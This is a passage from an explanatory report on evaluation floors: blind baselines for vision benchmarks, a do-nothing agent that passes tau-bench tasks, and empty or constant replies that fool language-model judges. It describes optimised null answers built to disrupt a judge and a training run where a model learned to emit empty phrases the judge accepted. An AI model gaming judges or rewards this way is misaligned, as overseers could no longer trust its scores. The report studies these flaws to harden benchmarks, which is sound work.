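Even after the correction, the models keep a quarter to two thirds of their above-chance performance without images, which is a serious problem for benchmarks meant to test vision. But the counts are inconsistent with one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy added by the images for every pair of model and benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% blind on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points.

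Two details of the set-up affect the blind scores. The prompts named the benchmark. In a side experiment, naming it raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, perhaps because the dataset or its patterns appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI's model ran at high reasoning effort with the images and medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes led to endless output. The researchers found no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets they checked.

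### A text-only model that beat radiologists

A general-purpose model may miss patterns that another model could learn from the same questions, so Asadi and colleagues trained a model to exploit them. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers, without the images, from ReXVQA, a very large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On a held-out test set, the trained model outperformed every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen released the base model about nine months before the benchmark came out, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

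This result should concern the benchmark's builders rather than radiologists, because the model cannot read X-rays. It had trained on 100,000 questions of exactly this kind and learned which answers tend to go with which wordings. Its score shows how many marks a model trained on similar questions, including a multimodal one, can earn from the text alone.

### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need the image, many benchmark builders tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks without images, once with the usual prompt and once with a notice that the image had been removed and a request for its best guess and a reason.

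Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told that the input was missing than when the input was removed silently. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better with silent removal in 23 subject categories, worse in five, and equally well in two. If the notice made no difference, a split at least that uneven among the 28 categories without ties would occur about once in a thousand tries, so the effect is probably real for GPT-5.1, the only model tested.

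The researchers propose that a model acting as if it has an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it treats its answer as a guess. They call this account of the mechanism inferential. It is possible, but the notice also included a request for a written reason and may have made the model more cautious in other ways.

Whatever the mechanism, a question that a model gets wrong when told to guess may still be answerable without its image, so removing the image without telling the model is the safer check. The instruction to guess is useful when a model would otherwise decline to answer, because declining scores zero and hides what the model could have guessed. Running both versions and taking the higher score gives a better estimate of the floor.

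### Two ways to answer without looking

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that mirages have two causes. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording without using visual information. In the other, the model forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and answers as if it could see that image. Either could raise a blind score, so the score cannot be used to tell which one occurred.

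They looked for the difference inside two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They rephrased each question four times and compared the replies with and without the image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the reply with the image mirage-like. If the model objected that it couldn't see anything when the image was missing, they labeled the reply with the image normal. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to tell the labels apart on pairs of near-identical questions about the same image. On VQA-RAD, the basic probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, against 62% and 59% for a classifier that used only the words of the reply. The probes were less accurate on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

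To explain why VQA-RAD was different, they measured how much the text of a question helps:

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

Ovis's Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. If the index uses natural logarithms, reading the question typically multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD, PHI averaged −0.41, so the question typically cut that probability by a third. Helpful wording therefore can't contribute much to mirages on VQA-RAD, and the researchers infer that the model was inventing images there. Removing clues from the text would help with textual bias but would not stop a model from inventing images.

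This is a reasonable hypothesis, and they present it as one. They did not alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changed, so all the evidence is correlational. Their labels are also uncertain, because a model that uses the image may give the same answer, in similar words, that it would have given by guessing.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation of why training produces such behaviour at all. Standard training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the best possible model that ignores the image has a training loss above that of the best possible model by

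H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose an image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the question alone leaves the odds even, ignoring the image costs one bit. If the question alone makes one answer 90% likely, ignoring the image costs only 0.47 bits. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or unrelated image, so nothing in training teaches a model to decline.

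### A benchmark that held up

Some benchmarks pass the blind test comfortably. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The models answer in their own words, and another model grades the answers against a list of required facts. People scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

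They ran the blind test three times. Only 4 of the 522 questions passed on all three attempts, while 67 passed at least once. This is the pattern that guessing would produce, and a small calculation shows how well it fits. Suppose that N of the questions are guessable, that the model has the same chance p of getting each of them right on any attempt, and that the rest never pass. The expected counts are then

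passed all three times: N × p³

passed at least once: N × (1 − (1 − p)³)

If 93 questions each have a 35% chance of being guessed correctly, the expected number that pass every time is 93 × 0.043, or 4.0, and the expected number that pass at least once is 93 × 0.725, or 67.5. The expected blind score is 93 × 0.35 / 522, or 6.2%, close to the actual 6.6%. Lucky guesses alone could therefore account for the four questions that passed every time.

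The assumption that every guessable question has the same chance of being answered correctly is surely false, and other mixtures also fit the two counts. Two questions that the model always gets right, plus 108 that it guesses correctly with a probability of 26.5% each, would also give 4 and 67, although they would predict a blind score of 5.9%, which is slightly too low. The counts are compatible with pure guessing but can't rule out a handful of questions whose text gives away the answer.

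Guo and colleagues attribute most of the blind passes to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. Random guessing would not quite match the counts, though. If each question had a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, the 67 that passed at least once would imply about ten that passed every time. A few questions also contain clues. One asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the blind model answered that a flood or mudflow had, and invented uprooted trees as evidence.

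The instructions make the 6.6% harder to interpret. The paper states that the blind run kept the prompt fixed, but the system prompt it prints for that run includes an instruction not to guess if information is missing. If the researchers used that prompt, the model failed some questions because it declined to answer, and it might have scored higher without the instruction. Blind scores would still have to be much higher to cast doubt on the main result.

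### High blind scores and models that ignore the image

A model with a high blind score may still use images when it has them, just as a doctor who can guess a diagnosis correctly from a patient's history may still read the scan.

The totals don't even show how many questions a model got right both with and without the images. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with images and 45 without. The number it got right both ways could be anywhere from 5 to 45. If it is 5, adding the image changed the outcome on 95 questions, 55 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The model clearly isn't ignoring the images in that case, but its totals are the same as if the overlap were 45. An evaluator should therefore publish results for individual questions as well as the totals, though even a correct answer both ways doesn't show that the model ignored the image when it was there.

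Ahmed and colleagues provide experimental evidence that one of the two behaviours can change with little change in the other. They trained models to answer questions shown with the right image and to decline those shown with a blank image or either of two kinds of wrong image. On a benchmark not used in training, the share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the right image stayed within one point. A model that declines scores zero on a blind test, so such training can nearly eliminate a blind score while hardly changing what the model does with a real image. However, across four training runs of one model, it wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of the valid images.

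Asadi and colleagues claim that current benchmarks often can't distinguish visual understanding from good guessing, and the evidence supports that. They do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. They also answer the objection that using text is sensible, pointing out that these benchmarks exist to measure vision and that a model with no image ought to ask for it.

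To find out whether a model uses the image, an evaluator has to change the image and see whether the answer changes. *Beyond Correct Answers* does this with paired images, and only a model that uses the images can reliably answer both questions in a pair correctly.

### Low blind scores and models that see badly

A low blind score shows that the model tested can't get the answers from the text alone, but it doesn't measure how well that model reads the image. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, LLaVA scored 50% blind, as the design guarantees, and 3.65 points more with the images, a gain that was not statistically significant.

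*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 four-option questions about scientific figures, with the options in four orders. The last two columns below are calculated from the models' scores.

| Model | With figure | Without figure | Mirage score | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.3% | 34.5% | 51% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.5% | 31.1% | 58% | 21% |
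| Ministral-3-14B | 43.3% | 30.6% | 71% | 30% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 39.0% | 30.1% | 77% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.6% | 33.5% | 87% | 63% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.1% | 31.2% | 86% | 55% |

All six blind scores are between 30% and 35%, so the text helps every model by about the same small amount. But the mirage scores range from 51% to 87% because the weaker models gain so little from the figure. For the two InternVL models, the gain of about five points was not statistically significant. Anyone who saw only the mirage scores might blame the questions, when the main problem is that these models read figures badly. The chance-corrected ratio is also unreliable for them because it divides by the small difference between the sighted score and 25%. Reports should always show the blind and sighted scores next to the ratio.

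A model can score much higher with the image and still misread it. Lu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra check the explanations that 15 models gave for their answers to 251 of the questions. Depending on the model, 8% to 57% of the correct answers came with an explicit factual error about the figure. In one case, the model chose the right cell type but attributed treated samples to the control group.

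### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

One remedy is to remove every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues propose a version of this called B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first takes the whole benchmark without images. The evaluator removes every question that at least one model answered correctly, then tests the models on the remaining questions with images. An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and drops any remaining questions it can answer. The researchers did not use that step in the results below.

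| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have been good. Suppose that no question in a four-option test contains clues to its answer and that three models guess at random. The probability that at least one of them gets a given question right is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, so the filter would remove more than half of the test. With five options it would remove 49%. Adding more models increases the share removed. Ahmed and colleagues report that for 46.1% of their questions, at least one of five models answered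 correctly without the image, and any such figure includes some lucky guesses.

Luck also distorts the scores on the remaining questions, because these are the ones that every model in the comparison got wrong without the image. If a model can't make out the image and gives the same answer it guessed without it, it will always be wrong, whereas on the full benchmark it would sometimes be right. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA questions, where random guessing would score 20%.

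A model from outside the comparison is not penalized this way. Suppose no model can make out the images in a four-option test. A model that took part in the filtering and always repeats its blind answer scores 0% on the remaining questions, while an outside model that guesses at random scores 25%. The outside model looks far better even though the two have the same ability. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that were not part of the filtering.

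They report that the ranking of the compared models changed on two of the three benchmarks, and take this as a sign that blind answers had inflated the original ranking. The changes are small. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro, where about five questions out of 428 now separate them, and on MedXpertQA-MM, where they had been 0.4 points apart. Chance could easily account for the MedXpertQA-MM swap. The MMMU-Pro swap is more interesting because GPT-5.1 had led by eight points on the full benchmark.

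Filtering also goes out of date. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, but the three newer models still scored 45% to 50% on it without images. Asadi and colleagues expect this to continue as public benchmarks end up in training data, so they recommend private or regularly updated tests. Repeating B-Clean for each new set of models keeps the comparison among them fair, but it produces a different set of questions each time, so scores from different years can't be compared.

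An evaluator can lose fewer questions to lucky guesses by borrowing the scoring rule of the Bangladesh bar examination study. The evaluator asks each question blind several times, with the options in different orders, and removes it only if the model is right every time. Random guesses and a habit of picking one letter would then remove almost no questions. The rule still removes questions that a model can answer reliably from the text, and it leaves far more of the benchmark for the sighted run.

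## Checking the grader with empty and constant answers

A blind test checks a benchmark's questions. An evaluator can check the grader by measuring the floor, which is the score it gives to blank replies, a constant answer or the record of an agent that took no actions. This takes little compute because no model has to generate the submissions.

### An agent that does nothing

*τ-Bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a policy document and tools for looking up and changing database records. Each conversation is graded by comparing the database's final state with the goal state that an annotator marked. For some tasks, the agent's replies must also contain certain text.

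In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

This happens because many of the airline customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so the grader passes both if the task has no required text. An agent that printed all the data did slightly better than the silent one, passing 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks only check for text that appears somewhere in the database.

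The benchmark also measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all of k attempts. The do-nothing agent scores 38% for every k because it does the same thing each time, but a real agent's score usually falls as k rises. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each task would score 70% on one attempt but only 24% (0.7⁴) on four, which is below the do-nothing agent's score.

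### Reading a score of 50% over a floor of 38%

The *TAU-bench Airline* page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard for AI agents lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at 50%. Subtracting the do-nothing agent's 38% leaves 12 points, and the correction for guessing used earlier for blind scores would give (50 − 38) / (100 − 38), or 19%. Both calculations assume that the agent passed every task that the do-nothing agent passes.

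That assumption can easily be wrong. On a multiple-choice test, luck can help with any question, but here the free marks belong to particular tasks, and an active agent can lose them by issuing a refund it should have refused. The airline set has 50 tasks, so doing nothing passes 19 of them and fails the other 31. Here are three agents that would all score 50%:

| | Passed, of the 19 tasks where doing nothing passes | Passed, of the other 31 | Share of the other 31 |
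|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 19 | 6 | 19% |
| Agent B | 10 | 15 | 48% |
| Agent C | 0 | 25 | 81% |

The corrected figure of 19% is right only for agent A. Agent C is far better at making changes, but it also makes changes when it should refuse, which could be expensive for an airline. An evaluator with per-task results can report the two groups separately. Even then, a pass in the group of 19 doesn't show that the agent understood the policy. The evaluator also has to check the log to see whether the agent looked up the booking and told the customer no.

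Thirteen of the 26 entries on the HAL page are below 38%. If HAL graded the tasks in the form Zhu and colleagues tested, those agents would have scored higher by doing nothing. The lowest entry, a run of DeepSeek R1, scored 10%, or five tasks, so it failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes. The grader fails an agent on those tasks only if the database has changed, so unless HAL also counted crashes as failures, this agent repeatedly altered records it should have left alone. Subtracting the 38% floor would give it a meaningless score of −28.

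HAL now uses a cleaned set for its main results. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the set keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and drops those with wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous descriptions, or dates that make the request impossible. The cleaning did not target the 19 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, and any number of them may remain. The floor of the cleaned set could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 73% (19/26), so the evaluator has to measure it again.

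### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks for

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use. The checklist has 43 items, according to co-author Daniel Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. The items cover whether only an agent with the target skill can complete a task, whether a pass from the grader means the agent completed it, and what the benchmark's builders report.

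Several items concern the floor. The correct answer or final state should be complex enough that a guess or a trivial change can't match it. Builders should provide an automatic solver that completes every task, as a positive control for the whole benchmark. They should also investigate odd results in pilot runs, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks. Finally, they should publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

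Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA met the checklist's item on trivial agents, and it used a search engine's results, a more capable baseline than a do-nothing agent. Seven of the ten had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in their grading. The checklist's items are not always easy to apply. Running a do-nothing agent would have exposed problems in both WebArena and tau-bench, but the assessors recorded them under different items. They marked WebArena down for faults in its implementation because the agent passes 4.4% of its tasks. They gave tau-bench full marks on that item, although the agent scores 38% there, and recorded the problem under the complexity of the correct answer instead.

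Builders should also try trivial strategies other than doing nothing, such as always returning the same answer. KernelBench asks models to write fast code for graphics processors and checks the output on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the output of some of the functions it tests barely changes across those inputs. One is mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to one, so their mean is 1/n whatever x is. Another is relu(x − 2). Relu replaces negative values with zero, so the result is zero whenever x is below 2. A program that always returns the right constant would pass both tests without computing anything.

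*CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through interactive psychology experiments, used a trivial agent to check its scoring during development. Its builders wrote a script that presses a random valid key on every trial, ran it ten times on each of ten tasks, and scored it with the same code as the real agents. After an early run, they tightened, replaced or dropped four measures that random responding passed too easily. In the later run, the script scored 1.0 for reaching the end of the experiment, so that measure can't distinguish a capable agent from a random one. Some statistical tests reach significance by chance, so the script scored 0.184 on the level that uses them. A real agent's score there should be compared with 0.184 rather than zero.

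### Blank replies to a language-model judge

An engineer can sometimes predict the floor of a grader like tau-bench's by reading its code. A language model used as a judge has to be tested. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a reply, and asked whether the reply matched the answer. The replies were ten constants, including a blank space, a colon, and phrases that open an answer without giving one. Every acceptance is a false positive. These are the false-positive rates of seven judges on one set of general questions:

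| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 49.2% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| Omni-Judge | 49.9% | 31.8% | 54.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 4.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| General-Verifier | 26.7% | 0.9% | 17.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude-4 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

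The average can hide a serious fault. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, averages 4.6% but accepts more than a quarter of blank replies, and it accepted 66.8% of them on a set of school mathematics problems. Testing it with only a colon would have made it look nearly perfect. Results also depend on the questions, since GPT-4o accepted 25.5% of blank replies on a different benchmark. It therefore makes sense to try several constants on one's own questions and report the worst result along with the average.

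A high floor affects a model's score only if the model gives empty or constant answers. Suppose a model runs out of tokens and returns nothing on 10% of the questions. A judge that accepts half of all blank answers would add five percentage points to that model's score, but nothing to the score of a model that always finishes.

The danger is greater when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because training can push the model towards whatever the judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues found the problem this way. In one of their training runs, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it produced phrases such as "Solution" with no solution after them.

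They fixed this by training new judges on an extra 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and labeled as wrong. The new judges accepted almost none of the constants. A judge that rejects every answer would also pass this test, so the researchers checked agreement with human graders on 500 real answers. The smaller new judge scored 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

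The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that robustness depends heavily on the prompt template as well as the judge, so a good result with one template may not hold with another.

### Constants designed to fool the judge

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024; published 2025) used the term "null model" in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* for a program that returns the same text whatever the question. They submitted null models to three popular benchmarks on which GPT-4 judged open-ended replies. Their best constant reply reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The best verified entry from a real model on AlpacaEval 2.0 at the time had a win rate of 57.5%.

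These numbers are not floors, because the researchers designed the text to disrupt how the judge read its evaluation form and then improved it with an automated search. Plain constant answers containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The same judge therefore had a floor close to zero but almost no resistance to deliberate attacks.

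A plain constant shows how many marks an incompetent but honest system would get, while an optimised one shows how many somebody could get by attacking the judge. The 86.5% means that a high score from an untrusted source proved little, not that honest entries on the leaderboard had inflated scores. The constants in Zhao and colleagues' study are somewhere in between. They look harmless, and one is just a blank space, but the researchers first noticed some of the phrases because they had emerged during training as answers that worked.

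Zheng and colleagues also found a weakness in AlpacaEval's length adjustment, which is supposed to offset the judge's preference for long replies. An earlier, handmade version of their constant answer had a raw win rate of 59.5%, and the adjustment raised it to 76.8% because the text was short. Anyone who adds a correction to a grader should rerun the null arm with the correction on.

### The same zero for stopping and for doing harm

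Graders can also give too little credit for inaction. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an observation by the HAL researchers that graders of web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card, a difference that would matter a great deal to somebody choosing an agent.

Such scoring also rewards guessing. Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay Sarah a bonus, and the company has four employees called Sarah. If the agent picks one at random, its expected score is 0.25. If it stops to ask and the benchmark counts that as a failure, it scores zero. More generally, let a correct action score 1, abstaining score a, and a harmful action score −h. An agent with probability p of being right gets a higher expected score by acting when

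p > (a + h) / (1 + h)

If a and h are both zero, acting is better whenever it has any chance of success. When a harmful action loses three points, the agent should act only if it is more than 75% sure of success.

Tau-bench gives an idle agent too much credit, and web graders give a cautious one too little, because both score only the outcome and not whether the agent had a good reason to stop. On tau-bench, an agent that does nothing passes when the right response is a refusal. On the other tasks, an agent that sensibly stops to ask gets the same zero as one that cancels the wrong flight.

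Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want benchmarks to label the cases where an agent should pause. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, their own system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and remained usable in 75% to 92% of the authorized scenarios. Both figures are needed because an agent that always stops would block every hazardous action but be useless.

A graded score can at least separate inaction from damage. *GoldiBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional editing software, measures how far the edited file is from the target file:

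closeness = 1 − (distance from result to target) / (distance from start to target)

A perfect edit scores 1, an untouched file scores 0, and an edit that makes the file worse scores below zero, with a minimum of −1. An agent that does nothing therefore averages zero, but so does an agent that moves half of its files halfway to the target and makes the other half worse by the same amount. Reporting the share of files that ended up worse would distinguish the two.

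### Judges that can't see the source

An evaluator can also keep the answers and remove the material the judge needs to check them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. The paper is a company preprint, and only 32 of the 81 predictions it tested met the bar the researchers had set in advance, so its measurements are more convincing than its theory.

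The three judges assessed a collection of claims with and without the source documents. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Without the documents, a judge therefore kept somewhere between 22% and 32% of its margin above 0.5.

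Nobody can reliably check a claim against a document they haven't seen, so the low blind score doesn't show that these are bad judges. In one case, an assistant told a user that the passages it had found didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

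The comparison is still useful because a judge that does equally well with and without the source either isn't using the source or is being tested on errors that are obvious from the text alone. In this study, the best judge without the source did much worse than the worst judge with it, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. A team with a weak judge should check what the judge is given before paying for a better one.

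In some of the experiments, the judges wrote their complaints in free text, and another model, the matcher, graded whether each complaint identified an error that human annotators had marked. Kumar and colleagues ran a null control on the matcher by pairing reviews with errors from different texts. It wrongly reported a match in 0 of 298 pairs in one collection and 3 of 300 in another.

That check didn't settle which matching rule to use. Under the matcher, showing a judge the source raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule, which gave credit when the judge quoted the marked words, the judge found 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge had quoted so much of each answer that its quotes included most of the errors. A constant judge that quotes the entire answer as faulty would score 100% under this rule, just as printing the whole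 database passes some tau-bench tasks.

The researchers also tested whether a model improves its work when it revises on a judge's advice. On a test of following instructions, the original replies met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, the revised replies met only 70%. When the model was told to revise the originals but given no feedback, its replies met 87%. With a perfect list of the failures, they met 90%, so the list accounted for only three of the six points gained over the original 84%.

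## Including clean cases in tests of detection

To make a case with nothing to match, Kumar and colleagues paired a review with an error from a different text. Clean cases are rarely that easy to build, because nobody can be sure that a real document has nothing wrong with it. An evaluator can use documents as they are, repair faulty ones, cut the answer out of a passage, or use material older than the thing the test looks for. Each method produces a clean case only if some assumption holds. If it doesn't, the evaluator will count correct detections as false alarms.

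### Unmodified originals

The easiest clean case to obtain is the original document, before anyone has planted an error in it. In their audit of AI peer reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, made three copies of each with up to four planted errors per copy, and kept the originals as clean cases. The originals are a very close comparison because they match the altered copies in subject, length and style.

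As with Litvak's psychology papers, though, the originals can have their own faults, so a complaint about one may be correct. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, raised 106 flags on the 15 original astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Counting all of those as false alarms would have made a good reviewer look very inaccurate.

The researchers therefore had each complaint judged separately. GPT-4.1 first selected the clear complaints and left out the vague ones. Three models from different companies, each given the full paper, voted on general complaints. Two models given the cited papers ruled on complaints about citations, and a third broke ties. Short Python scripts checked complaints about numbers, and Skepthical's mathematics module checked the mathematical ones. Each complaint was classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

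By this method, about three of Skepthical's 106 flags on the astrophysics papers were false (2.8%), as were about four of its 99 flags on the machine-learning papers (4.0%). Excluding two open-weight reviewers that detected almost nothing, all nine systems had less than 9% false flags in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of the nine had less than 10%. The other three, which were single models with a long, structured prompt, had between 11.5% and 22.7%.

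These verdicts are much less reliable than the verdicts on planted errors. The judges could check a review against a record of each planted error, and their votes on whether the review had caught it had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. The correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 for votes on whether a general complaint about an original was false. The one check against a human covered only the planted errors in a single paper. Skepthical's mathematics module also helped to judge Skepthical's own flags, and it could easily repeat a mistake it had made in the review. Mathematical flags accounted for half of all false positives, so Skepthical's low rates deserve more caution than the others.

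### False flags per case and per flag

What the audit calls the false-positive rate is the share of flags that were false, not the share of clean cases that were flagged. The difference matters, as the results for GPT-5.5 on the 15 original machine-learning papers show:

| | One-sentence prompt | Long structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 131 | 69 |
| False flags | 12 | 9 |
| False flags per paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |
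| Share of flags that were false | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Planted errors caught in the altered copies | 63.9% | 81.1% |

With the long prompt, the model made fewer false complaints, but a larger share of its complaints were false. Both happened because it also dropped 59 flags that were not judged false. The long prompt roughly halved the number of general complaints, which are rarely wrong. An author would have had fewer false complaints to answer with the long prompt, although any one complaint was more likely to be false. (The drop from 12 to 9 is too small to show that the prompt really reduces false flags.)

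Neither row gives the share of papers with a false flag. The nine false flags could all have been on one paper or spread over nine, so that share could be anywhere from 7% to 60%. For the 12 false flags, the range is 7% to 80%. An editor who sends back every flagged paper needs to know this share, and an evaluator can supply it by publishing the number of false flags on each paper.

The rate per flag also depends on how many real faults there are to find. On a flawless paper every flag is false, so the rate is 100% whether a reviewer raises one flag or fifty. The audit's rates are low partly because the "clean" papers had many real faults to flag. If Skepthical had raised the same three false flags on the astrophysics papers but only 27 others, its rate would have been 10% instead of 2.8%. An evaluator therefore can't put a rate per flag into the likelihood ratio, which needs the rate per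 clean case.

### Repaired versions of faulty items

When an evaluator starts with items that have known faults, such as programs with a recorded bug or papers with a published correction, the clean case is the repaired version. This has an advantage over planting errors because the faults are real mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may not reflect the natural mix of errors.

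However, a repair only removes the fault that somebody noticed. A paper that needed one correction may well need another, and the repair can create a new fault. One of the audit's planted errors changed a constant from 360 to 370 in one section while two other places in the paper still gave 360. Correcting a wrong number in one place and overlooking the others produces the same kind of inconsistency. If a reviewer pointed it out, the evaluator would record a correct finding as a false positive.

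Before using a repaired item, the evaluator should search it for other occurrences of whatever the repair changed. It also helps to have someone look for faults in both versions without knowing which is which.

The repair may also leave traces, such as a sentence in a different style, that let a detector tell the versions apart without detecting the fault. To test for this, the evaluator can run a sham control by making harmless edits of a similar size to other items and checking whether the detector's output changes.

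### Material from before the phenomenon

Someone testing a detector of AI-written text can use text from before the AI existed as clean cases. Nobody has to inspect each item, because the AI could not have written any of them.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025, running the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that the detector classified with high confidence as AI-written. It flagged virtually none in the three cycles before ChatGPT, which is evidence that it wasn't simply reacting to the earnest prose of admissions essays.

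Every applicant submitted five essays, so a false-positive rate near zero per applicant suggests a rate well below 1% per essay, unless the errors were concentrated in a few applicants. If the detector had wrongly flagged 1% of human essays, with independent errors, 4.9% of honest applicants (1 − 0.99⁵) would have had at least one flag. Isley and colleagues also found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants, although earlier research had reported that detectors were biased against people writing in a second language.

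The clean essays came from an application cycle with a deadline of December 1, 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few applicants, if any, could have used it. If the deadline had been a month later, some of these essays might have been AI-written, and correctly flagging them would have counted against the detector.

The same method gave a less reassuring result for web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web contains AI-generated or AI-edited text, using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of regular scans of the public web. They set their detectors to flag 1% of the human-written text in labeled benchmarks, then ran them on 30 control crawls from before January 2022, when the GPT-3.5 models entered circulation.

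| Human-written text | Share flagged by the main detector |
|---|---|
| Benchmark text used to set the threshold | 1% |
| English-only pages in the control crawls | 4.5% |
| Bilingual pages in the control crawls | 28.5% |

The bilingual pages contained English and at least one other language. Anyone who trusted the 1% would have concluded that AI had written more than a quarter of these pages before ChatGPT existed. That is more than the 20.2% the researchers estimate for bilingual pages in August 2026, after correcting for the detectors' errors. The false positives were concentrated on particular websites. This suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates, which a benchmark of ordinary prose would hardly test.

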